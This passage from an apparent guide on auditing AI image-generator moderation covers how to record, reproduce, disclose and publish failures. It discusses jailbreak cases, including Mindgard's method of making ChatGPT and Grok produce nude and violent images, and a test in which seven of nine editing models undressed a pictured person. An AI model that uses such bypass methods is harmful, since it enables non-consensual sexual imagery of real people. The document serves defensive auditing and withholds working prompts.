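| Bicycles | Default | 16 / 500 | 9 / 300 | **Not tested** | 0 / 40 |
| Bicycles | Permissive | 58 / 500 | **Not tested** | **Not tested** | **Not tested** |
| Umbrellas | Default | 0 / 300 | 2 / 300 | **Not tested** | **Not tested** |
| Umbrellas | Permissive | **Not tested** | **Not tested** | **Not tested** | **Not tested** |
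| Kites | Default | 3 / 300 | **Not tested** | **Not tested** | **Not tested** |
| Kites | Permissive | **Not tested** | **Not tested** | **Not tested** | **Not tested** |

The auditor made 2,240 requests but left 17 of the 24 combinations untested. An overall failure rate would not show this gap, and it would depend heavily on how many requests the auditor made for each combination.

If the requests were independent, finding no failures in 300 gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the failure rate, while finding none in 40 gives about 7%. If an adaptive search generated the requests, neither bound applies, and the auditor should report "none found" with the search method and its budget.

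To compare the routes fairly, the auditor can use the same target pictures for each one, as Lee and colleagues did. Otherwise, editing might look safer than text only because its targets were harder to draw. Earlier benchmarks can't easily supply results for the missing routes, because the three image-generation benchmarks that Lee and colleagues list for comparison each covered only one of the four.

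Few audits have the budget to test everything. Covering three languages would turn the 24 combinations into 72, which would require 216,000 images at 3,000 each. The auditor has to prioritize combinations that many users can reach and that could cause serious harm. In this example, the next tests should probably combine pictures at the default setting, which every customer can do and nobody has tested, since they would add much more than another 500 text prompts about bicycles.

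## Writing up the findings and deciding what to publish

Developers need enough detail to reproduce each failure. Outside readers need to know how much to trust the results, but most have no use for a working attack. The auditor can serve both groups by keeping a full record of each finding and publishing only part of it.

### The record of a single finding

A finding is one type of failure, which may have produced many pictures. For example, 2 of 300 requests to edit a picture on the imaginary service from the coverage table produced a forbidden umbrella.

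| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | U-02: closed umbrellas in edited street photographs |
| Policy clause | "Images must not feature umbrellas." Under version 3 of the criterion, closed umbrellas count if the handle and canopy are visible |
| System and dates | Version 3.2, 9–11 March 2026 |
| Settings | Public API, default moderation, one uploaded picture, instruction in English |
| Access | Black-box, through an ordinary paid account |
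| Search result | 2 failures in 300 editing requests, both of this type |
| Repeat test | 200 identical requests: 12 blocked at the output stage, 170 pictures without an umbrella, 18 with one |
| Success frequency | 18 of 200 requests, or 9.0% (95% interval 5.8–13.8%) |
| Automatic judge | Flagged 23 of the 188 delivered pictures |
| Human verdict | Two people checked all 188 and confirmed 17 of the flagged pictures, plus 1 that the judge had missed |
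| Severity | Low: the umbrella is clear but never the main subject |
| Effort | 150 requests per failure during the search, 11 per failure with the working request |
| Suspected failing layer | Image filter, which may not recognise closed umbrellas (unconfirmed) |
| Restricted evidence | Instruction, uploaded picture, request IDs and the 18 images, in an encrypted folder that only the audit lead can open; deletion due on 11 March 2027 |

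An entry without a version or date can be ambiguous. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 is dated 8 September 2026, and Images 2.6 launched 57 days later, so an undated finding from that autumn about "ChatGPT's image generator" could be about either version.

The auditor should also record which channel they used, because the same model may sit behind different filters. In *API Issue*, the forum user complained that the API, under its permissive setting, refused requests that ChatGPT always accepted, though one complaint is weak evidence about how the two channels differ. The user had asked for six images and received only an error message with a request ID, which a developer may be able to use to find the request in its own logs. The user also described calls that return fewer images than requested without explanation, so the auditor should record both the number requested and the number returned.

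Auditors should record the suspected layer as a guess. In the example, the 12 blocks at the output stage make the image filter the most likely layer, but an auditor with black-box access can't see the filter's scores.

Real public records can be much shorter. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), from a company that tests the security of AI systems, has fields for the vendor, the product, a summary and the dates of discovery, disclosure and publication. According to the summary, it was possible to bypass OpenAI's safeguards and make sexualised images of real and fictitious people. That is enough to warn the public, but the record has no field for settings or the number of attempts, so a reader can't tell from it whether the method worked once or nearly every time.

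### Making a random failure reproducible

A screenshot of a moderation failure doesn't show how often the failure happens. The same request might get past moderation every time or once in 10,000 attempts, and the developer would treat those two cases very differently.

An auditor who finds a failure should repeat the same request, with new random noise each time, and count the failures. This count should exclude the original picture, because the auditor chose the request after seeing that picture fail. If 20 repeats produce no failures, the result is 0 of 20, not 1 of 21. The original is still a moderation failure, and the record should describe it as "seen once, with no failure in 20 repeats".

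The developer can also use the frequency to decide how many times to try. At 9%, ten attempts would all fail to produce the umbrella about 39% of the time, and an engineer might then close the case as impossible to reproduce. A 95% chance of seeing at least one umbrella takes 32 attempts, or about 50 if the true frequency is at the bottom of the interval, so the record should specify at least 50.

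Spreading the repeats over several days helps reveal changes to the generator. If 100 requests on 9 March produced 10 umbrellas and another 100 on 11 March produced 8, the difference could easily be chance. If the counts were 18 and 0, the developer probably changed something in between, and a pooled frequency of 9% would describe neither day.

If the system lets users choose a seed, the auditor should record it along with the image size, the number of denoising steps and the guidance weight. With white-box access, saving the noise array itself is safer, because another version of the software may turn the same seed into different noise. A saved seed lets an engineer trace one bad picture through every layer of the system. However, a seed that fails once may fail every time, so a failure rate of "100% of attempts" could describe a single draw of the noise. The auditor should also record how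 often the failure occurs with new noise, because that is what users would encounter.

### What the whole report contains

The report combines the finding records with the information that readers need to interpret them:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Scope | The clauses, versions and settings in the audit, and what the auditor left out and why |
| Budget | Requests, images and hours of human review, both planned and actual |
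| Stopping rule | The original rule and every departure from it |
| Calibration | The judge's precision and recall for each category, the number of human labels and the written criteria |
| Denominators | For every rate, whether it counts images, prompts or whole attempts |
| Coverage | The full coverage table, including the empty cells |
| Null results | Every search that found nothing, with its budget and any evidence that the method worked |
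| Conflicts of interest | Who paid, who labelled the images, who could change the text and what the auditor sells |

The RISE paper by Kharlapenko and colleagues handles several of these parts well. For example, it explains that the researchers left out Midjourney because it has no public API suitable for controlled tests. Without that explanation, a reader might wonder whether they had tried Midjourney and found nothing.

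The paper also warns that it measures budgets in calls to the generator but calculates success rates per prompt. At three calls per prompt, a budget of 1,500 calls tests 500 prompts. If 16 prompts succeed, the success rate is 3.2%, but a reader who divides 16 by 1,500 gets 1.1%.

An audit report should print each version of its calibrated criteria with the dates on which it applied, because any change to the criteria can also change the success rate. Kharlapenko and colleagues froze their criteria before the main comparisons but made "minor adjustments" for some of the stronger services. Those adjustments may have been sensible, since a stronger service can produce new kinds of borderline picture.

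Null results are easy to leave out because they seem to contain no news, and reporting them requires evidence that the search worked. Before reporting that SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt had no confirmed successes on DALL·E 3, Kharlapenko and colleagues ran all three in their original settings and came within a few percentage points of the published results. This showed that their versions worked, so the null results are evidence about DALL·E 3 under the stricter judging. They had less evidence that their version of JANUS worked as well as the original, whose code and starting prompts weren't public. They tried three sets of starting prompts, and all failed on DALL·E 3. Their version did succeed against a weaker system, so it wasn't broken, but the original starting prompts might have done better.

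Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers decide which parts of an audit to check more closely. If an auditor sells a rival filter, for instance, readers may want to see how borderline images affected the failure rate. A conflict doesn't make a result false, and few people without a commercial interest have the skills and access to run these audits.

### Keeping claims within the evidence

The finding record and the coverage table support fairly narrow claims, which are easy to inflate in a summary:

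| Evidence | Claim it supports | Overstated claim |
|---|---|---|
| 18 umbrellas in 200 repeats of one request | Version 3.2 delivered an umbrella in 9% of repeats of one editing request that had already failed | The umbrella filter fails 9% of the time |
| 2 umbrellas in 300 editing requests | A search with 300 requests found two failures, both with closed umbrellas | One edit in 150 by ordinary users produces an umbrella |
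| No bicycles in 40 requests over several turns | A small search found no failure of this kind | Nobody can get a bicycle by revising a picture over several turns |

The first overstated claim generalizes from one carefully chosen request to the whole filter. The second equates the auditor's search with ordinary traffic. Both would probably make the service look worse than it is, while the third makes it look better.

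An accurate headline number can still mislead. The RISE abstract names DALL·E 3, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2 and gives a human-confirmed success rate of "up to 13%". That figure is for DALL·E 3, and the rate on GPT-Image-2 was 3.27%. Someone who read only the abstract could easily attribute the 13% to the wrong service. Giving all three rates would have made this less likely and added only a few words.

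### What researchers publish and withhold

Kharlapenko and colleagues plan to release the code for their search, their local test system and the judge's criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury. They withhold the strategies, prompts and unsafe images. They also withhold the judge's criteria for hate and suicide, which they think people could misuse more easily. The paper prints only masked examples of the images.

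Li and colleagues were more open with DREAM, releasing their code and large sets of the prompts it had produced. They describe the tester as a well-meaning owner with full control of the system, and they trained DREAM on models that anyone can download. RISE's best strategies came from searches on live commercial services, so publishing them would have exposed those services more directly.

An auditor can't assume that prompts found on an open model are safe to publish, because attacks can carry over from one system to another, as some of DREAM's did to commercial services.

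One argument for openness is that other people can check the work. Because the DREAM prompts were public, Kharlapenko and colleagues could retest them on DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2 under a stricter judge, and almost none succeeded. The earlier success rates no longer held under those conditions, which suggests that releasing the prompts gave attackers little help against those two services by the time of the retest.

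Other researchers will be able to test whether RISE works by running the released code, which uses a public language model and an open image generator. But they can't confirm the published success rates without the prompts or the images, and nobody can rerun the search on DALL·E 3 because OpenAI has retired it.

Publishing prompts can also help defenders. Li and colleagues trained models further on DREAM's prompts, and the models then resisted harmful prompts both inside and outside the training set. A developer can get this benefit from a private report, but an open model may have no single developer to send the report to, and its makers may never hear of it.

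The main argument for restriction is that a working request saves an attacker most of the effort. In the umbrella example, an outsider starting from nothing would need about 150 requests per failure, and publishing the request would cut that to 11. This hardly matters for an umbrella, but for sexual images of real people it could turn an attack that takes patience and skill into one that anybody can copy. Publication is also irreversible, whereas an auditor can release withheld material later.

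Releasing the search code but withholding its results is a compromise that offers limited protection. Someone with the code could still find new strategies with a few thousand requests. Those requests would cost money and might attract the service's attention, which would deter casual attackers much more than determined ones.

Withholding the criteria for hate and suicide stops readers from inspecting them where they have the most reason to. The human labellers agreed least about hate, and they also disagreed often about suicide. There is still a fair reason for caution, because a detailed criterion can guide an attacker's search as well as a judge's decisions. Kharlapenko and colleagues tuned the criteria to give partial successes intermediate scores, which helps the search improve.

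For a live service, an auditor can usually publish the policy clause, version, settings, counts, judge's errors and a general description of the failure, but restrict access to the request that worked and the images. A reader could roughly repeat the failure from a description like "closed umbrellas in edited street photographs", so for a harmful category the auditor might publish only "a known object in an unusual form". Once the developer has repaired the fault, the auditor can publish more, at a time agreed with the developer.

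An auditor can make restricted evidence easier to trust by letting an independent reviewer inspect it and confirm the counts. The auditor can also publish a cryptographic hash of the evidence archive, a short string calculated from its files. Changing even one character in the archive would produce a different hash, so a later reviewer can verify that the archive has not changed. The archive should include a long random string, because otherwise someone could guess a short prompt, hash it and see whether the result matches.

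### How OpenAI reports its tests

Developers publish their own safety tests in system cards or model cards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists one for Images 2.6, released in November 2026. The cards for the previous two versions show how much a change of metric can hide.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, gives full counts for a test with prompts written to produce violations. OpenAI let the model generate the images, and an automatic grader judged each one ten times and took the consensus. OpenAI then measured which of the violations its prompt check and its image check would have caught. It tested the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it draws:

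| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violations, according to the grader | 685 (22.0% of images) | 464 (6.7% of images) |
| Violations that the image check caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violations that the prompt check caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violations that at least one check caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violations that both checks missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
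| Missed violations as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The last two rows use the same missed images with different denominators. As a share of all images, the two modes look almost equally safe. But the checks missed about three times as large a share of violations in thinking mode. OpenAI says this mode produced fewer violations because it was trained to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. The remaining violations may have been subtler and harder to catch. A developer deciding which layer to improve needs the share of violations missed, while the share of all images is closer to what a hostile user would experience.

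An outsider can also use these counts to work out how much each layer contributes. In standard mode, the prompt check caught 60 violations that the image check missed, and the image check caught 129 that the prompt check missed, so removing either check would have let many more violations through.

OpenAI changed the format for Images 2.5 in September. The newer card gives results for nine policy areas, which the April card didn't, but it drops the breakdown by layer and reports only percentages.

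Without the counts, a reader can't easily tell how strong the evidence is. For extremism, the card reports that 0.00% of prompts led to an unsafe picture. All the percentages in that category are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts. If there were 39, and they were a random sample of such requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. OpenAI warns that sample sizes differ between categories and that this affects precision, but it doesn't publish the sizes.

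The change of format also makes the two cards hard to compare. For standard mode, the April card reports missed violations in 0.87% of images from Images 2.0. The September card reports an unsafe outcome rate of 1.64% for Images 2.0 and 1.09% for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst. The newer model therefore did better than the old one in the September test, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Comparing its 1.09% with April's 0.87% would make it look worse. The prompts, the grader or the way of counting may have changed between the cards, and outsiders can't find out which.

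The September card marks 12 of its 60 comparisons with Images 2.0 as statistically significant. OpenAI says it didn't adjust for the number of comparisons, so about three could pass the threshold by chance even if nothing had changed. All 12 concern the balance between safe pictures and blocks.

Outsiders can't check the grader either. Taking the consensus of ten judgements reduces random errors, but it wouldn't correct a grader that consistently misses closed umbrellas. Neither card compares the grader's judgements with human labels or reports how often the system blocks harmless requests. For images that could help someone make a biological weapon, the April card describes a test set of 772 images and calls the monitor's precision and recall "comparable" to those of OpenAI's text systems, without giving either figure. The September card repeats the comparison but omits the size of the test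 set.

### How Google reports its tests

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for Nano Banana 2, names the kinds of safety test Google ran, including attacks by specialist teams and evaluations by staff outside the development team. It also lists the forbidden content, such as sexually explicit material and hate speech. But it gives no failure rate for images and no number of prompts, so outsiders have no result to check.

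The same card reports quality much more precisely, with scores for Nano Banana 2 and rival generators on visual quality, editing and other tasks, and a margin of error for each score. Google can evidently run large comparisons and report their uncertainty.

For more on safety, the card refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which covers the underlying language model. That card reports changes from the previous model, such as −3.1% for the safety of text answers to text prompts and −2.3% for text answers about images. These figures don't measure whether the generator draws forbidden pictures. They also come without a baseline, so if −3.1% means a drop of 3.1 percentage points in violations, the rate could have fallen from 4% to 0.9% or from 40% to 36.9%.

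Developers have good reasons to keep their test prompts private, since attackers could study published prompts, which would then no longer be a fair test. Those reasons don't apply to sample sizes or error rates. OpenAI published far more about its classifier for child sexual abuse material, including separate sections on offline tests, live use, performance across demographic groups and trials by partners. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that platforms need such information to use a classifier well, and that classifier makers had withheld it partly because none wanted to go first. A company that builds on an image generator has the same need, and disclosing that a category contained 39 prompts would not help an attacker.

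## Disclosing a failure to the developer and to authorities

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately tells a developer about a flaw and withholds the details from the public until the developer has had time to fix it. Security researchers developed the practice for software bugs. It works less well for moderation failures, which often have no single fix and which most companies' bug bounty programmes exclude.

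### The steps of coordinated disclosure

Take the auditor who got forbidden umbrellas from an editing service in 18 of 200 repeats of one request. The disclosure could go like this:

1. Choose the channel. The developer may handle content failures separately from security bugs, and a report in the wrong queue can sit there for weeks.
2. Send a minimal report with the policy clause, version, dates, settings, frequency and a short description. Offer the working request and the images separately.
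3. Obtain an acknowledgement from a person. An automated receipt shows only that the message arrived.
4. Agree a publication date, and agree what the developer has to change before both sides call the failure fixed.
5. Verify the fix on the live service.
6. Publish the agreed details, including any disagreement about whether the fix worked.

The first message can be very short:

> Version 3.2 of your image-editing API returned images of umbrellas, which your policy forbids, in 18 of the 200 times we sent the same request on 9–11 March 2026 with default moderation on. We can send the request and the images by a secure route of your choice. Please confirm by 27 March that someone is looking into this. We would like to publish a summary, without the request, on 15 June.

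The number of repeats matters to whoever receives the report. Brown and Jaycox, who work for Google, explain in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) that when staff can't reproduce a reported failure, they don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the failure happens once in a hundred attempts.

The code of conduct in Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* prohibits participants from sharing material involving nudity or graphic violence, so an auditor with a sexual or violent finding should ask before attaching images. The auditor should never send suspected child sexual abuse material to the developer as evidence, and should handle it under the emergency procedure agreed with a lawyer before the search.

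Microsoft's code also warns against submitting large numbers of reports that no human has checked. A search can easily produce 300 confirmed pictures of closed umbrellas, and these belong in one report.

Companies differ most over the publication date. Microsoft says its review typically takes two weeks, but doesn't promise a date for the repair. It requires researchers to keep bounty submissions confidential until the repair is made, and to withhold exploit details for another 30 days. A researcher who imposes a deadline loses the bounty. Google asks for "reasonable notice" and time to make repairs, but Brown and Jaycox write that it pays for bugs without trying to control what researchers disclose.

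An auditor whose finding can't earn a bounty has little to lose by setting a deadline. However, anyone who takes part in Microsoft's programme accepts its terms, and it isn't clear how far the confidentiality rule applies to unpaid reports about content. An auditor who submits a report without asking first may give up the right to publish.

### Failures without a single patch

A programmer can often stop an attack on a software bug by changing a few lines of code, but an image generator's developer who blocks one prompt may leave thousands of similar ones open. Brown and Jaycox think that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks (ways to get past its safeguards) and that fully preventing them may be impossible.

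"Publish after the fix" is a poor rule because the two sides may disagree about whether the failure has been fixed. If the developer blocks the umbrella request on Monday and the auditor gets an umbrella with a slightly different request on Tuesday, they could argue for months about whether to restart the waiting period. A fixed publication date avoids this. The auditor can still postpone it if the developer is making real progress, and can leave the working request out of the report whenever it is published.

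Several companies may have the same weakness. Suppose one request gets past the moderation of three services, and the auditor tells only the first. If the auditor publishes once that company has fixed the problem, customers of the other two are exposed. It is better to tell all three at once and set a common publication date, though more people then know about the weakness and publication has to wait for the slowest company. The auditor also needs permission to test each service. Microsoft, for example, says it can't authorise research on anyone else's systems.

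### What the bug bounties cover

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. These programmes have well-staffed channels, but the three largest companies in this field pay little or nothing for ordinary moderation failures:

| Company | Ordinary jailbreaks and content failures | Where to report them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside the public safety programme, with case-by-case exceptions | The safety programme if there is a direct path to harm, or a private campaign |
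| Google | Outside the AI reward programme | The reporting function inside the product |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Typically earn no bounty | The Researcher Portal, under "AI derived harm" |

OpenAI's position has softened a little. In an older version of its rules on Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for companies, OpenAI wrote that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", excluded them from the bounty and sent researchers to a separate form. In March 2026 it opened a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for some kinds of misuse that aren't security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Most of its scope concerns AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's own information and evasion of account restrictions.

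This programme still excludes jailbreaks and general ways around the content policy that have no demonstrated safety or abuse impact. But OpenAI may reward other flaws if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". An auditor who can make fake nudes of real people has a good argument that the first condition is met. The second is harder to meet, because a moderation failure often has no discrete remedy. OpenAI also runs private bounty campaigns on particular harms, but the examples it gives concern biological risks.

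For attacks that use hidden instructions to hijack a victim's agent, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least half the time. That would be a bad threshold for images, because it would exclude the umbrella failure, which a persistent user could easily reproduce.

OpenAI pays well for the bugs its bounty program covers. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new maximum, announced in November, is for exceptional critical findings.

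Google launched an AI reward programme in October 2025, with basic rewards of up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google excluded jailbreaks because it doesn't consider such a programme the right format for content issues. It wants people to report them inside the product, with details of the model and the context.

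Brown and Jaycox had given more specific reasons the year before. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person using it, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google also pays only the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to tell when two jailbreaks are the same. These are reasonable objections to paying for each bug, but they are weaker for image generators, because a fake nude made in one user's session can badly hurt someone who has never used the product.

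Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in October 2026, offers $100 to $30,000 for security flaws. Content issues typically don't earn a bounty, but they have a category in the ordinary reporting portal. The program refers researchers who find flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. An auditor with black-box access often can't tell whether a bad picture got through because of OpenAI's model or Microsoft's filter, so the safest course is to report it to both companies and tell each about the other report.

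### Mindgard's reports on ChatGPT and Grok

In February 2026 the security company Mindgard described a way to make ChatGPT produce nudes and put the faces of public figures on them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Mindgard then altered its prompt and kept getting worrying pictures, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026).

Mindgard next found that a small variation on a popular, harmless prompt led ChatGPT to make sexual and very violent pictures that the prompt hadn't explicitly requested. Mindgard reported this to OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. The researchers believed OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block.

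In June the BBC contacted OpenAI about the finding. OpenAI replied that it had investigated and added safeguards against this type of prompt, and that it uses several layers of protection. Mindgard said that further small changes still produced disturbing pictures. The researchers also told the BBC that another way to make fake nudes of real people still worked despite OpenAI's earlier fix, and they made a new image to demonstrate it.

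The BBC looked at a number of the pictures, so there is little doubt that ChatGPT produced them. How often the method worked, before or after the new safeguards, is much less clear because neither Mindgard nor OpenAI gave a rate. Mindgard sells this kind of testing and benefits from the publicity, while OpenAI has an interest in describing the problem as handled. The public would have learned more from a count, such as "40 of 200 requests before the change and 6 of 200 after it", than from either company's statement.

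OpenAI may have acted only because a journalist called, or it may already have been working on a repair that took several weeks. The order of events fits either explanation. An acknowledgement from a person in May, with a date for the next update, would have removed most of the doubt.

The BBC didn't publish the prompt. Mindgard published its own account on 22 June, and Malwarebytes chose not to link to it, partly because of the pictures. But the Malwarebytes article summarised the technique, and a summary of a simple trick may be enough for a reader to reproduce it.

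In July, Mindgard said that the same technique worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that the researchers provided a video of it working, but that Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt. Mindgard responded that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. This is plausible, since a prompt that works only occasionally can easily fail in a short test. But the same explanation could be given for almost any failed replication unless the researchers also publish their success rate.

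SpaceXAI didn't respond to Axios. Its terms of service warn that Grok may produce sexual or violent material if users choose certain features or use suggestive language. An auditor therefore can't assume that a picture that breaks OpenAI's policy also breaks SpaceXAI's. Fake nudes of real people, which Mindgard thought possible, would be a much clearer failure than a stylised picture of gore.

### Shane Jones and DALL·E 3

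When two companies share responsibility for a product, one may refer a report of a failure to the other. In late 2023 Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, found what he considered a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's DALL·E 3, which Microsoft used in its own image generator. He reported it internally, and Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend the model. Jones says Microsoft's legal department then demanded that he delete the letter, which he did.

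In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington State. Both companies answered that his technique did not bypass their safety systems. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. This time he described pictures from Microsoft's Copilot Designer, including unrequested sexualised images of women. After CNBC reported on the letters and repeated some of his tests, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts involved.

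Part of the dispute may have been about definitions. If a filter examined a picture and let it through, the company can truthfully say that nobody bypassed the filter, but the picture may still be a moderation failure. An auditor can avoid this argument by quoting the policy clause in the first message and leaving out the word "bypass".

Jones was an employee, so he had more to lose than an outside auditor and fewer choices about publication. Article 87 of the AI Act now extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

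### Legal protection for good-faith researchers

Many terms of service forbid users from bypassing safeguards or generating the kinds of picture that an audit looks for. A researcher may therefore break the contract just by running the search without the developer's permission. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research.

Microsoft promises not to sue researchers, or report them to the police, for accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. It treats research within that policy as authorised under US computer crime law, and waives site rules that conflict with the policy, but only for such research. It keeps the right to decide what counts as good faith, and says it gives heavy weight to whether the researcher asked in advance.

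The promise can't bind other companies, including OpenAI when Microsoft uses OpenAI's models. It doesn't exempt researchers from criminal law, so they still may not make prohibited images. It covers research under a programme focused on security, so a search for forbidden pictures may fall partly outside it. An auditor should describe the planned search to Microsoft and get a written answer before starting.

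Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Brown and Jaycox say this allows journalists, academics and security researchers to report problems through the feedback buttons. The exception is some help, but it is much less specific than a promise not to sue.

In the United States, the Department of Justice told prosecutors in 2022 not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing. Its definition of security research also fits work on flaws that expose passwords much better than tests of whether an image generator produces prohibited images.

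Auditors are more likely to lose access than to be sued. An automatic system can't easily distinguish an auditor from an attacker, since both send hundreds of suspicious requests, and it may suspend the account halfway through the search. Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies should offer both a legal safe harbour and a technical one that would protect approved researchers from suspension. The main objection is that attackers could pose as researchers. Registering accounts in advance reduces this risk, and Microsoft already asks Copilot researchers to include a set string of letters in their account names where possible. The string helps sort traffic, but anyone can add it, so the company would also have to check who the researcher is.

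### A standard form for AI flaws

A software flaw can get a public identification number, which lets several companies discuss it without confusion. Moderation failures have no equally established system. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard AI flaw report, broader disclosure programmes, and a shared centre to pass reports on to every company affected.

A common form would help most when several services share a weakness, because the auditor could send each one the same description and change only the version, settings and frequency. Companies could also use it to search earlier reports for duplicates. But two reports with identical fields might describe different failures. "Forbidden object in an edited photograph" could mean that the filter misses closed umbrellas, or that it never checks edited pictures. The form therefore needs a field for the suspected cause, marked as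 a guess.

A shared centre would create a risk by collecting working attacks on many live services in one place. It could avoid much of that risk by storing only descriptions of the attacks and letting auditors send the working requests directly to each developer.

### When authorities must or may be told

An auditor who finds umbrellas has no general duty to tell the government. The main legal duties fall on companies and depend on whether anyone has been harmed.

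Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice should send a first report within 10 days of learning that their model was involved in a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to health or a breach of those fundamental-rights rules.

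A failure that an auditor finds in a controlled test and that hurts nobody would not normally meet this definition. It might if someone used the same weakness to make and spread fake nudes of a classmate. The developer may not know which has happened, so a careful auditor states in the report whether they have seen signs of real misuse. A small image generator may also fall outside Article 55. The Act has a similar duty for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring, but an ordinary image generator isn't usually one of them.

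Other duties depend on the content:

| Who | What has happened | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting service in the EU | It suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Tell the police or courts promptly (Digital Services Act, Article 18) |
| Online service in the US | It learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service | Report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children |
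| Platform covered by the US Take It Down Act | A person validly requests removal of an intimate image of them, real or AI-made | Remove it within 48 hours |

EU rules on intimate images are still changing. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) explains that Directive 2024/1385 requires member states to criminalise creating sexually explicit fakes of a person without consent and then making them available to the public. The paper also describes an amendment to the AI Act that would ban systems designed to create such images, and systems without reasonable safeguards against them. The European Parliament approved the amendment in June 2026, with the ban due to take effect on 2 December, but the Council of the EU had not yet formally adopted it when the paper was written.

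A rule about reasonable safeguards gives audits a new legal use. A developer could use an auditor's report to show that its safeguards work, or a regulator could use it to show that they don't. Everyone involved should discuss this before the audit begins, since a developer may refuse access if it fears that a regulator will use the report against it.

Auditors may also approach authorities voluntarily. This makes most sense when the developer doesn't answer, when people are already being hurt, or when no particular person or organization is responsible for fixing the failure. The last two conditions applied when the research group AI Forensics examined Hugging Face.

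### AI Forensics and the image-editing tools on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million Spaces, small apps that let people run AI models in a browser. Its rules forbid sexual content made without the explicit consent of the person shown. Bouchaud and Semenzin used three methods to test how well Spaces enforced this rule.

On 25 June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. A language model then read the code of the Spaces that produced images or video. Only 3% contained any check on the output, and none checked the input. Most of these checks were the old Stable Diffusion safety checker, whose gaps researchers had described in 2022. A review of the code can miss protections elsewhere, such as safety training in the model itself.

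The researchers also tested the models behind the Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant for image editing. They gave each of nine models an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain instruction to undress that person. Seven complied. Because the researchers did not disguise the request, this is strong evidence that those seven had no effective protection of their own. The other two might have complied with a different wording, so the test is only weak evidence about them.

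For the third test, they put their own image-editing Spaces online and recorded each request. Every user received an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% concerned a minor.

The researchers call the 73% a lower bound, because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual use. But it could also be too high, because people who got an error message may have reworded their request and tried again, and someone who wants a fake nude may be more persistent than someone who wants a background removed. An AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand but give no error rate. The 6.7% labelled as concerning minors is about 53 requests. If the model mislabelled 2% of the sexual requests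 about adults this way, about 15 of the 53 would be mistakes. Even so, dozens of such requests in a week, on a few unadvertised apps, are alarming.

The researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses. This protected users who had done nothing wrong, but it also meant the data couldn't help the police find the people who had asked for abuse images. Before a similar study, an auditor should decide with a lawyer and an ethics board whether to record this information, because if it isn't recorded, nobody can recover it later.

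Coordinated disclosure was awkward here because the models and the Spaces had many different makers. Before publishing, Bouchaud and Semenzin told Hugging Face, the one company that could act on all of the Spaces, and they included some of its feedback. They recognised that their report might lead more people to the tools, but people were already using them on a large scale, and they decided that continued silence would do more harm. This argument is persuasive for publishing the general finding. There was also little reason to keep their test instruction secret, since anybody could have thought of it.

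The report appeared on 28 July. Two days later the French news site Clubic reported that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, was referring the findings to three authorities. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, names them as the European Commission, Pharos (the French police's portal for illegal online content) and Arcom, the French media regulator. According to Brandstätter (2026), in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*, the Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the Digital Services Act and to parts of the AI Act that would take effect on 2 August.

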